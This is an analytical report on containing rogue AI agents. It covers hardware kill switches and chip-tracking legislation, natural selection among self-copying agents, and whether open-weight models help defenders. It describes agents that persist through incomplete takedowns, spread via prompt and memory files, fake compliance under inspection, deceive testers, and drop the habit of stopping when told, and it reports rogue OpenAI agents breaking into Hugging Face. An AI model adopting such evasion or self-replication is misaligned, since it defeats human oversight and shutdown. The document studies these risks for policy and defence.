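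Smaller models make the problem worse, since some need only one or two data-centre chips and others run on gaming cards. Petrie and colleagues consider restrictions on small-scale computing "largely futile", since bad actors can always find some unrestricted hardware. They suggest that small clusters might run without a licence, to protect ordinary users from abuse. If that exemption covered a single eight-chip server, a rogue copy of a leading open model could run without a licence too.

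A government could set the limit lower, but Ansari reports a warning that setting it low enough to block attacks by very small models would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses. For gaming cards and hidden stockpiles of chips, Petrie and colleagues would rely instead on intelligence agencies, aided by AI, to find the people misusing them.

Some chipmakers may also stay outside the scheme. Petrie and colleagues admit that any state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by making them without guarantee processors. Ansari reports that experts disagree about how close China is to matching the best Western chips, and cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own industry. A mandatory kill switch under American control would give China another reason to build its own chips.

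### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours decentralisation but also wants a way to slow AI down. In his essay *d/acc* (2025), he calls for decentralised, democratic efforts to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves. According to Coinlive, the essay also proposes a global "soft pause" button that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years if AI seemed about to become catastrophically dangerous.

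In one version, large-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that needed weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, the hardware would stop. The same signatures would work for all the hardware, so the signers could not stop one company's machines while keeping another's running.

A decentralist can accept this more easily than ordinary central oversight, because no single body can keep the hardware running or use the switch to punish a critic, and nobody has to inspect what people are computing. Aiming for 90–99% instead of 100% also means that consumer computers don't need a switch and nobody has to force small countries to take part.

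But the same features make the soft pause poorly suited to stopping a single rogue agent. The signers can't pause just one building or one model, and agents on exempt hardware would keep running. Suppose the world had ten million AI chips and rogue agents were using 10,000 without the switch. The agents' share of the chips still running would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the pause stopped 90% of all chips, and to 10% if it stopped 99%. The pause might also shut down the AI systems that defenders were using to look for the agents.

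A chip kill switch makes more sense as a way to delay the training of more capable models, which could give people time to improve their defences or track down copies by ordinary means. One critic told Buterin that the idea was naive without military enforcement, and that such enforcement would not happen. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but said the same was true of almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI.

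### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia opposes kill switches of any kind. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that kill switches create single points of failure and would help hackers. He compared them to the Clipper Chip, a US government scheme of the 1990s that gave officials a way to decrypt phone calls. Researchers found flaws in it and the government dropped it. Reber rejected comparisons to features that let people remotely wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those features.

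Petrie and colleagues had published answers to several of these worries a few months earlier. They would make the whole design public, and outside experts would take sample chips apart to check that they matched it. States could require all or most members of a group to sign a rule before it took effect. A basic set of permitted uses, which they compare to a bill of rights, could keep running even if the authority refused to renew a licence. The circuit that destroys a chip after tampering would have no remote trigger, so a hacker could not use it to ruin chips around the world.

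Shared keys do reduce the danger of a single point of failure, but how much depends on the number of signatures a chip needs.

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Signers who must refuse, or fail, to stop them | Keys a thief needs to keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |

Under Buterin's three-of-three rule, a single signer's failure to sign would cause a worldwide pause. If each signer had an independent 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any week, an accidental pause would happen about once every six years. Requiring only two of three signatures would cut this to about once in 6,400 years, but a thief would then need only two keys to forge licences. Requiring three of five signatures protects fairly well against both accidental pauses and forgery, but it means getting five bodies to cooperate.

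Sharing the keys doesn't protect against a flaw in the mechanism. Anyone who found one might be able to stop or unlock every chip with the same design. Publishing the design would make it more likely that friendly researchers found the flaw first, but engineers can't fix a finished circuit the way they fix software. Nvidia's objection is therefore strongest against a secret switch that one government controls, but it is still a good reason to test even a public design with shared keys for years before putting it in most of the world's AI chips.

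Many governments would object to kill switches however well they were engineered. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist giving a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, the power to disable those chips. Allegations alone led Chinese regulators to summon Nvidia in July 2025 over possible backdoors in its H20 chips, though the company denied installing any.

Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing could be seriously abused. But they argue that states would probably adopt it only if they saw AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that those states would then impose some form of oversight anyway. They also offer a version that would verify how people use chips but couldn't stop them, so it wouldn't be a kill switch. This version would avoid most of Nvidia's objection.

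### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to stop people smuggling advanced AI chips to China and would not require a kill switch. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

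The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported chips had gone somewhere they shouldn't. This could mean inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues location signals would let the government approve more exports without allowing more smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

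According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Banks's office, sources expected in July that the bill would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. It was still under negotiation in mid-November, with the final text due in December, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, complains that the deadlines have grown too long. In the March version, basic checks would become compulsory within a year of the bill becoming law. Commerce would then have until the end of the second year to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them if it chose to.

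The bill would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, or affect a rogue agent running on an exported chip in its approved location. If it passes, it may help with shutting down AI mainly by giving manufacturers practice in building checks that owners find hard to fake. The bill would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of where exported chips are, which a later shutdown scheme would need.

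### What OpenAI wants from hardware

In a September 2025 speech, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, asked for a different kind of switch, saying that safety has to be "built into the hardware". He objected that current safety software is designed on the assumption that people can pull the plug, and warned that "the models are really devious", according to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*.

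Ho proposed putting real-time kill switches in the system that distributes work among a cluster's chips. He also wanted the chips to have sensors to detect unusual computing patterns and secure areas to enforce safety policies. These would let a company stop agents in its own data centres even if the agents had tampered with its software, which might have been useful during the attack on Hugging Face.

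OpenAI has since built its first AI chip, Jalapeño. In a September 2026 interview, Ho explained how OpenAI could make inference cheaper and faster by controlling more of its hardware (Lorica, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*). Even if OpenAI put a kill switch in every Jalapeño, it could stop an open-weight agent only if the agent was running on one of those chips.

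## Natural selection among agents nobody can halt

When police and hosting companies remove most rogue copies but not all, the survivors tend to be those that were hardest to find or quickest to replace what they lost. If the survivors' own copies share those qualities, agents that are good at persisting will come to make up most of the population, whatever their developers and operators intended. Biologists call this natural selection, and it could make a population of rogue agents harder to stop the longer it lasted.

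### Variation, inheritance and differing success

Natural selection requires that the members of a population differ, that their offspring resemble them, and that some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave. It can act on agents that have no goal of surviving. An agent that starts extra copies of itself because of a badly worded instruction can leave as many descendants as one designed to spread.

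| Part of the agent | How copies come to differ | How a new copy inherits the difference | How it might help the copy persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone fine-tunes, merges or compresses them | It loads the changed file | A smaller model runs on more machines |
| Prompt | A person or the agent edits the instructions | It receives the edited text | An added line says to keep a spare copy with another host |
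| Memory | Each copy records its own experiences | It receives its parent's notes | The notes list hosts that don't check identities |
| Tools | Copies install or write different programs | It installs the same programs | One program finds unguarded machines faster |

Selection has no effect on a population of exact copies, so something has to introduce differences. Many people do this on purpose with open-weight models, and agents can do it too. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI agents as a kind of artificial life, points out that agents can pass prompts, memory files and configurations to their descendants, and that edits to these can act as mutations.

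An agent can also pass on what it has learned, which animals mostly can't do through their genes. In Anthropic's replication test, small models did better when they could use their predecessors' notes. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They expect AI to evolve faster than living things, partly because it can pass on what it learns and partly because it could improve itself by design instead of relying on lucky mutations.

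### How quickly a variant can take over

Suppose 1% of a population belongs to a variant that grows by 5% a day, while the rest grows by 2%. There is one copy of the variant for every 99 others. If growth compounds continuously, the ratio after *t* days is:

ratio = (1/99) × e^(0.03 × t)

The variant makes up half the population when the ratio reaches 1:

t = ln(99) / 0.03 ≈ 153 days

After another 153 days, the variant makes up 99% of the population. These times depend only on the difference between the growth rates, so they would be the same if defenders were shrinking the variant by 1% a day and the rest by 4%. With an advantage of one percentage point, the variant would take about 460 days to reach half the population.

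Real growth would be less steady. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that when random shocks hit the population, a variant takes at least as long on average to overtake a rival as this kind of calculation gives. In some of its simulations, selection took more than 2,000 generations of AI to bring the population close to its long-run state.

Incomplete takedowns can speed up selection. Suppose 10% of ordinary copies survive each police sweep, compared with 50% of a hardier variant, perhaps one that spreads its accounts over more hosts. Each sweep then multiplies the ratio of hardier to ordinary copies by five. A variant that starts at 1% of the population makes up about 5% after one sweep, 20% after two and 56% after three.

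Three sweeps in quick succession would still cut a population of 10,000 to about 22, which might be few enough to remove by hand. But if the survivors multiply between sweeps, each sweep removes a smaller share of the population than the one before.

| Sweep | Hardier variant's share before | Share of all copies removed | Hardier variant's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 88% | 20% |
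| 3 | 20% | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 56% | 68% | 86% |
| 5 | 86% | 55% | 97% |

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help to escape it. They compare this to how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and insects to pesticides.

The example assumes that hardier copies multiply as fast as the others between sweeps. But a copy that hides well might earn less and start fewer copies. If sweeps came every 30 days, a hardier variant would shrink as a share of the population if its daily growth rate were more than about 5.4 percentage points below its rivals'. Chance also matters when there are few hardier copies. A single hardier copy in a population of 100 has only a one in eight chance of surviving three sweeps if it does not reproduce.

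Defenders therefore have good reason to act while there are few copies and to change their detection methods, because a trait that protects a copy from one method may be useless against another. If a trait protects against every method, repeated sweeps mostly make it more common among the surviving copies.

### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known evolutionary argument about AI in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). He was writing mainly about systems that companies and armed forces choose to use, so his argument doesn't depend on agents escaping. Competition pushes these organisations to hand more work and decisions to AI, because those that hold back fall behind. The systems that do best under this pressure will spread, and Hendrycks expects deception and the pursuit of power to be among the traits that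 help.

In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", Dan Hendrycks argues that species that behave selfishly towards other species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. "Selfish" here describes the effect of behaviour, not its motive. Suppose a company uses two AI assistants, one that keeps its records in a standard format and one whose records no other system can read. When the company cuts costs, it may replace the first and keep the second because the second is too much trouble to replace. If many companies do the same, assistants that are hard to replace become more common, although no one set out to build them.

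An AI system could be dangerous in this way without being very intelligent. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give the example of the rabies virus, which has evolved to manipulate the behaviour of mammals although it has no mind.

### Domesticated agents and feral ones

In "The Selfish Machine?" (2025), a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they compare it to domestication. People with foresight choose which systems to develop further, and they can choose docile and obedient ones, as breeders did with dogs and cattle. Boudry and Friederich see no clear reason for selfish systems to win, even in a ruthless market, because the people choosing don't want them.

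Their reply is fairly strong against Hendrycks's account of companies if buyers can tell what they are getting. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) doubt that buyers can. Developers have to judge a complicated system mostly by how it behaves, and tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Developers also select for intelligence, which may make an AI system better at deceiving the people who test it. Cattle breeders did not select for intelligence, and breeding a cow to give more milk does not make it better at opening gates.

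The reply fails once no human does the selecting, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. They agree that superintelligent AI systems "going feral", reproducing without supervision and competing in a truly Darwinian way, could gravely endanger human societies. Boudry still disagrees about how close this is. Müller and colleagues take Palisade's replication experiments as a sign that the step from breeding to uncontrolled evolution is already possible, though no one has yet found a population of agents that sustains itself. Boudry seems right that AI is not feral today, but that offers little reassurance about open-weight models, because developers stop choosing which versions survive as soon as they publish the weights.

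It can also be hard to tell whether people still control a population's reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure this with an "evolvability risk assessment", which would examine the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities.

Agents that escape human control might still keep traits that humans gave them. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values from their training text, take their goals from users and have no drive to preserve themselves. This may be true of a rogue agent at first, but selection can act on agents without such a drive. If one copy's prompt happens to tell it to keep its service running no matter what, and this helps it last, that prompt will spread.

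*Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) found that escaped farm animals and crops can evolve quickly but do not simply turn back into their wild ancestors. Some traits people bred into them are useful even without people. Feral Soay sheep have kept a light coat that people once selected for, because it helps them in the wild, and Gering and colleagues suspect that genes for fast growth and high fertility often help too.

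AI companies train agents to work for days without help, fix their own mistakes and manage money. These skills would also be useful to an agent with no owner. Politeness might survive too, if it pleased customers or did not put the agent at a disadvantage. The habit of stopping when told to would probably disappear, because copies that obeyed would stop running.

### Copying a personality instead of a model

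An agent can have descendants without copying its weights. In 2026, some writers on AI safety began to discuss "personality self-replicators", agents that copy the text files containing their instructions, character and memories, and run them on any available model. OpenClaw, a free program for running long-lived agents, already stores an agent's identity and memories in files with names such as SOUL.md and MEMORY.md. The agent rereads these files as it works and can change them. Najarro and colleagues describe a study in which six OpenClaw agents ran on different models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and the closed Claude Opus 4.6.

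A personality is far easier to copy than a model. If the files that define it take up 100 kilobytes, they are about 16 million times smaller than the weights of Kimi K3. A copy needs only a small rented computer and an account with a company that sells access to a model. It can also switch models, as MJ Rathbun did when its operator rotated between several companies.

Selection could probably work faster on personalities than on weights. An agent usually still runs after someone changes a sentence in its prompt, so many variants can compete. But if the developer of a closed model learned to recognise a harmful personality, it could cut off every copy using its service, though the same prompt files might still work with open-weight models. Personalities are also inherited less reliably, since another model may interpret the same instructions differently.

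Spore.fun, which has run agents with their own wallets since 2024, aims to breed them. According to Najarro and colleagues, its designers built in both mutation and selection. An agent's descendants inherit parts of its configuration. People have limited means to intervene because the agents run on blockchains and in trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that even the machine's owner can't easily inspect or alter. An agent's success depends on markets, online attention and dealings with people and other agents, rather than on a score the designers set.

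Spore.fun shows that some people will deliberately create all the conditions for natural selection outside a laboratory. It is not evidence that selection has made agents harder to stop, because Najarro and colleagues report no measurements of how long descendants survived or whether later generations did better than earlier ones. An agent that raises money by issuing tokens succeeds partly by attracting buyers, so this environment probably favours publicity more than hiding.

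### Evolution in tiny language models

The clearest experiments use much smaller models. Hintze (2026, *Self-Replicating Language Models*) built models with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, small enough to train from scratch in each generation. Each model writes a "genome", a program that builds and trains its offspring, and the offspring learns to write the same program. Mistakes in writing the program act as mutations.

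Hintze began with a poor replicator, whose offspring were exact copies only 5.5% of the time, and gave 100 of them equal computing budgets. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. All 88 models in the last generation that could still reproduce had inherited the same two mutations. Each mutation had accidentally disabled two settings, which made the models learn better. Models with these mutations spread because they left more working descendants, not because Hintze chose them.

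An earlier run selected parents by how quickly they replicated. In one generation, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation.

Evolution improved models only slightly when Hintze applied it to their weights. A small program copied a model's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result, while selection favoured models better at a simple game of catching falling blocks. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. The models that could still reproduce improved from 50% to 57–60% accuracy on average, because most changes that had any effect broke the copying program. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out.

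Twelve of the populations at that rate survived because mutation stopped. In each, a small error had turned the line of code that changed the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. The models then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. A rogue agent that copies a file of weights makes perfect copies from the start, so its weights won't evolve unless someone, perhaps the agent itself, retrains them.

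A lineage in which only one part of the genome varied much did far better. It reached a perfect score on the same game in 107 steps, because the changes seldom damaged the parts it needed to copy itself. Rogue agents might get a similar benefit from keeping their weights fixed and varying their prompts, notes and tools.

Parts of the genome that didn't help the lineage slowly decayed. In another experiment, the genome carried 100 facts that had no effect on success, and 26 of them contained errors after 300 steps. Computers normally copy prompts exactly, so a safety instruction would not decay by itself. But if agents rewrote their prompts in each generation, nothing in the process would protect an instruction that didn't help them persist.

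Retraining a large model takes much more computation. Hintze trained an untrained copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a real but very small language model, on text the original had written. After about two days on a powerful chip, the copy beat guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as its parent did. Training a population of 100 much better copies would have taken about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. He did not test copying the weights and then fine-tuning them, which takes less computation and which he considers the most likely route for a large model.

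### Scarce resources in simulated worlds

An agent that costs more to run can make fewer copies of itself on the same income, so scarce computing affects which agents spread as well as limiting evolution. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents spend energy on every word they produce, earn it by doing jobs and shut down when they run out. Larger models used more energy than they gained, even when the researchers removed the extra energy penalty for size. In such conditions, selection might favour a small agent that uses little energy over the most capable one. Each copy could then do less damage, though there might be more copies.

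Agents already differ in ways that selection could act on. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents in a simulated world without telling them to survive or reproduce, and some reproduced anyway when energy was plentiful. When two agents were about to starve, those built on GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while those built on Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared their energy in 83%. Describing the world as a game cut GPT-4o's attacks to 17%, so a small change in the prompt may matter as much as the choice of model. The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition, and the researchers did not follow these traits over many generations.

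*TerraLingua* (2026) followed agents through births and deaths in a similar world, where offspring inherited their parents' personality traits with small changes. The researchers programmed these mutations and the rules of survival, so the simulation can't show that agents would create such conditions themselves. But the agents also left written notes, which later agents read and revised after the writers had died. Some notes contained plans for sharing food, and others contained orders for everyone to report to a command post. If rogue agents left notes on public websites, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, later agents could still read the advice after a takedown had deleted every copy that wrote it.

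### When selection favours being useful

Whether selection for persistence makes agents harmful depends on how they get their resources. A rogue agent that sells translations has to satisfy its customers to pay for its computing, but one that runs on stolen computing has no such constraint. Ball hopes that agents without owners will find lawful work more rewarding than crime.

Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to study natural selection among AI systems when helping people slows a system's own growth. Copies of a system often fail together because they share weights or infrastructure. If people then restore only the systems that helped them, selection can favour helping because it insures a system against these failures. But people must be able to tell which systems helped, and the systems must need people to restore them. An agent that can restart its own copies needs this insurance less.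 Even where selection favours some helpfulness, the help may not outweigh the harm the systems do.

Punishing bad behaviour can also produce the wrong kind of agent. Lo and Zhao compare four types: one that ignores people's wishes, one that complies, one that only appears to comply and one that escapes control. In their example, complying reduces growth by 10%, appearing to comply by 15% and escaping by 20%. Inspectors misjudge one in ten agents of the first two types, and a penalty reduces the growth of any agent they judge to be bad. The table gives each type's growth as a share of what it would be without these reductions.

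| Penalty | Ignores people's wishes | Complies | Appears to comply | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

When the penalty is weak, agents that ignore people do best. When it is very harsh, agents that honestly comply lose so much from mistaken punishments that those faking compliance grow faster. Honest compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a severe blacklist with many errors could favour the agents it was meant to exclude, and that better inspection would help more than harsher punishment.

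Good behaviour may also fade once people lose control of the agents. If helping brings no reward and makes agents multiply 5% less in each generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish agents falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 generations. This requires selfish variants, which somebody can easily make from an open-weight model.

Experiments on cooperation give some grounds for hope. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had recent models write strategies for a repeated game in which players can cooperate or exploit each other, and let the more successful strategies spread. It found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), the more successful half of the agents survived each round and advised newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5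 Sonnet but fell among those built on GPT-4o, according to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026).

That difference may not be due to selection, because a model might drift towards cooperation just by repeatedly rewriting its strategy. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* therefore adds a comparison group without selection. All these agents were also cooperating with one another, not with people. Rogue agents that cooperated by sharing money, warnings and spare machines would be harder to shut down.

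## Do widely available models help defenders contain rogue agents?

Many supporters of decentralization accept that some agents will go rogue and that nobody will be able to stop them all. They expect that a much larger number of agents working for people will hold the rogue ones in check by repairing software, watching networks and tracing stolen money. If they are right, publishing the weights of capable models makes people safer, because anyone who needs protection can run a good defensive agent.

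Vitalik Buterin argues for something like this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He criticises a scenario, co-written by Kokotajlo, in which one AI system gains enormous powers and kills almost everyone while other people's defences hardly improve. Buterin thinks defence is unrealistic mainly when one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants capable AI to spread widely enough to prevent this. He would put more effort into making software, buildings and people harder to attack, and less into hunting for attackers, as RAND's "hunter/killer AI" would. But he doesn't think publishing the weights is enough to justify speeding up the most advanced AI.

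### When better models favour the defender

To contain rogue agents with agents of their own, defenders need models about as capable as the attackers', more computing power, and targets they can harden faster than attackers can exploit them. Lawful users will probably have far more computing power than rogue agents, although most of it will be used for other work. The other two conditions are less certain.

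Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe a 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe about what happens when both sides put more effort into looking for flaws. At first this helps the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Eventually it helps the defender, because a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws. Suppose a program has 50 flaws, the attacker finds each with probability *a*, and the defender independently finds and fixes each in time with probability *d*. The chance that the attacker finds at least one working flaw is:

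P = 1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))^50

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a way in |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 10% | 99% |
| 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 5% |

The defender benefits only by keeping up with the attacker. If the attacker finds 99% of the flaws but the defender has an older model and fixes only 90%, the attacker has an over 99% chance of finding a way in. New code also brings new flaws, so a program that changes every week may never reach the bottom of the table.

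Buterin expects important software to become secure once good bug-finding agents are widely available, because developers can run them on every version before releasing it. He concedes that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws in the short term, and that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers and defenders that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. In 23 contests of 15 minutes, two teams of agents each defended a computer and attacked the other team's identical one. Defenders fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while attackers broke into the computer in 28.3%. But defenders fixed a flaw and kept the computer's services running in only 23.9% of cases, and did so with no break-in in 15.2%. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers'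 success rate, so the defenders' apparent advantage depended on counting any fix as a success.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2

Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself when OpenAI's rogue agents broke into its systems in July 2026. It said in a blog post that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, was part of its response, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). The commentary does not explain what the model did or why Hugging Face chose it over a closed one.

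Investigators have good reasons to use a downloaded model in this situation. They have to show the model malicious code and stolen passwords, which a closed service may mistake for an attack and which the victim may not want to send to another company. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A victim that sent its evidence to OpenAI would have sent it to the company whose agents were attacking, although OpenAI did not yet know this. It is unclear whether Hugging Face considered any of these reasons.

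The attackers included an unreleased OpenAI prototype, so an open model can apparently be useful to a defender even against agents built on a newer closed model. But nobody has shown that GLM 5.2 helped end the attack or that a closed model would have done worse.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired in 2026

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck says people found most of the 2026 flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*).

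Attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of published software flaws. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws newly known to be exploited, including old ones, by the number newly published. This ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws whose discovery researchers had credited to AI. Garrity concludes that access to better models is currently more likely to help defenders than attackers.

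A falling ratio is not very reassuring, though, because it falls whenever people publish more flaws that no attacker wants. The number of exploited flaws matters more. Garrity counted 495 in the first half of the year, and VulnCheck's total was 1,363 by mid-November. If both counts used the same method, the pace rose from about 80 a month in the first half to nearly 200 a month after that. Google's narrower count also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026).

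Attackers are also exploiting flaws faster. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers suspect that attackers use AI to compare a program before and after a repair, find the flaw, and attack people who haven't installed the update. Releasing a repair can therefore increase the risk to those people until they install it.

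Finding flaws has become much easier than repairing them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 published flaws to them by mid-year. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. The ledger may not include every repair, but the gap is very large.

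Even rich companies have struggled to keep up with newly found flaws. ProPublica reported that Mythos found 90 critical flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint in April, and that a manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. In October, the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped accepting private reports of minor flaws because they were getting so many.

These figures are consistent with Buterin's hope that defenders will win eventually, but they don't show that defenders are winning now. They also provide little evidence about open weights. Mythos is a closed model, and Anthropic accounts for only about 0.5% of the year's published flaws. The rest came from many researchers and companies, as a decentralist would expect, but nobody has counted how many of them used open-weight models.

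### The organisations that don't install updates

Defenders have to protect every system because an attacker can choose the weakest. Murphy and Stone call the worst-protected companies "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Many such companies have avoided attacks because skilled criminals are scarce and had better targets. AI reduces the effort each attack takes, so these companies become worth attacking. Publishing a better model does not help a company that ignores updates.

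A decentralist can reply that containing self-copying agents doesn't require protecting every machine, just as vaccination can end an epidemic without reaching everyone. In the earlier example where each copy produces about 3.3 successors, the number of agents would shrink if defenders hardened a little over 70% of the suitable machines.

Automatic repair could make that coverage affordable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA. AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched about two-thirds, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Somebody still has to install the patches, and hospitals and power companies have to test them first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI tools holds back defenders in critical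 sectors but not attackers.

Hardening software doesn't stop an agent from renting machines, though. Reducing the number of rogue agents also isn't enough if a single copy can cause a catastrophe.

### Engineered pathogens

Software developers can send out a fix in hours, but nobody can protect billions of people from a new virus that quickly. If a rogue agent helped someone release an engineered virus, defenders could use equally capable agents to design a vaccine, but people would still have to make, test and distribute it while the virus spread.

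Buterin's answer is to prepare in advance. He estimates that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and strengthening immune systems could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission 18-fold, enough to stop even measles.

That calculation requires almost everyone to have the protection. Suppose an infected person would normally infect 15 others, and the measures apply to a share *c* of the situations in which people infect one another. The new number is:

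R = 15 × (1 − c + c/18)

At 50% coverage R is about 7.9, and at 90% it is still 2.25. Coverage has to reach about 99% before the disease dies out. For a disease that normally spreads to three people, 71% coverage would be enough.

Buterin admits that many of his measures could not realistically be put in place quickly today. He is replying to a scenario with extremely fast technological progress, in which if one AI can cover fields with factories, a rival can install air filters. He also argues that a good chance of even partial failure would deter a powerful AI from attacking. That might deter an AI with a strong position to lose, but probably not a terrorist or an agent following a badly worded instruction. The argument that many good agents can hold the rogue ones in check is therefore weakest for biological weapons, because publishing a dangerous model could help an attacker at once,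 while the defences would take years to build.

### Defenders that share the attacker's faults

A thousand defending agents are less useful if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes were independent, two agents would both miss only 1% of attacks, and ten would almost never all miss the same one. But suppose each agent misses 91% of the attacks of one kind, which makes up a tenth of all attacks, and only 1% of the rest. Each agent still misses 10% overall, but two agents both miss 8.3% of attacks, and ten all miss 3.9%.

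Buying models from several companies only partly solves this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than by chance. More capable models also make more similar mistakes, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). These results come from forecasting and question answering, so the overlap may differ in security work. Ghanem calls it a hypothesis that models which write, defend and attack software will all fail together.

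Defenders can reduce the overlap by using tools that are not language models. A mathematical proof that a program can't make a certain kind of error doesn't depend on a model detecting that error, though someone still has to specify the right thing to prove. Open weights also help a little, since defenders can retrain a model on attacks it previously failed to detect. But if most defenders download the same few models, publishing weights may make their defenses more alike.

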